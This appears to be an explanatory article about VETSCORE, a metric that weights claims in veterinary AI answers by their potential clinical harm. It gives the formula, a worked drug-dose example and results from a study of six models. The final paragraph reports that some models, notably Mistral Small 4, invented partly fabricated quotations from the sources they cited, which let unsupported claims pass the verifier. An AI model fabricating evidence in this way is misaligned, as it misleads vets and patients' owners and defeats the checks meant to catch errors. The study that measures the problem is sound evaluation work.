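*VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) weights claims by the harm they could do, whereas filtering and factual precision give a wrong publication year the same weight as a wrong drug dose. The team developed the method for answers to veterinary questions, and some of them worked at PrimVeterinary, a company that runs a service answering such questions.

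A language model splits each passage into claims and checks them against the excerpts that the answer cites. Separately, it rates the harm that could follow if a claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating doesn't depend on whether the claim is correct. With harm rating $w_i$, and $v_i$ equal to 1 if the excerpts support claim $i$ and 0 if they don't, the score is

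$$S = 1 - \frac{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}\,(1-v_i)}{\sum_i w_i^{\,p}}, \qquad p = 2.426$$

The researchers chose $p$ so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 5 therefore counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1.

Suppose an answer contains a drug dose rated 5 and three minor details rated 1. If only one of these four claims lacks support, ordinary factual precision is 75%, whichever claim it is. The weighted score is 6% if the unsupported claim is the dose and 98% if it is a minor detail. This score depends heavily on the ratings, though. If the model rated the dose 3 instead of 5, an unsupported dose would give a score of 17% instead of 6%.

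The weighted score is an average, so one unsupported dose among 20 supported claims with the same rating would lower it only to about 95%. Flagging each unsupported high-risk claim individually is therefore safer, and Kartáč and colleagues suggest doing this in live systems.

One study tested the method on real queries from a veterinary service. Of 100 sampled queries about treatments, guidelines and recent evidence, 67 remained after filtering and paraphrasing. Six models answered each one, and veterinary experts and students judged 4,986 claims from the answers. The automatic scores correlated highly with the experts' judgements, even when small models did the checking.

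The study also found a problem that a test with fixed documents would miss, because the models supplied their own evidence by quoting from the articles they had read. Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source word for word 93% of the time, and nearly all the rest were faithful paraphrases or differed only in formatting. For Mistral Small 4, a smaller open model, only 42% matched exactly, and more than 14% were at least partly invented. VetScore's verifier judges claims only against these excerpts, so a false claim supported by an invented quotation can pass. A working system would have to check that each quotation appears in its source before using it as evidence.
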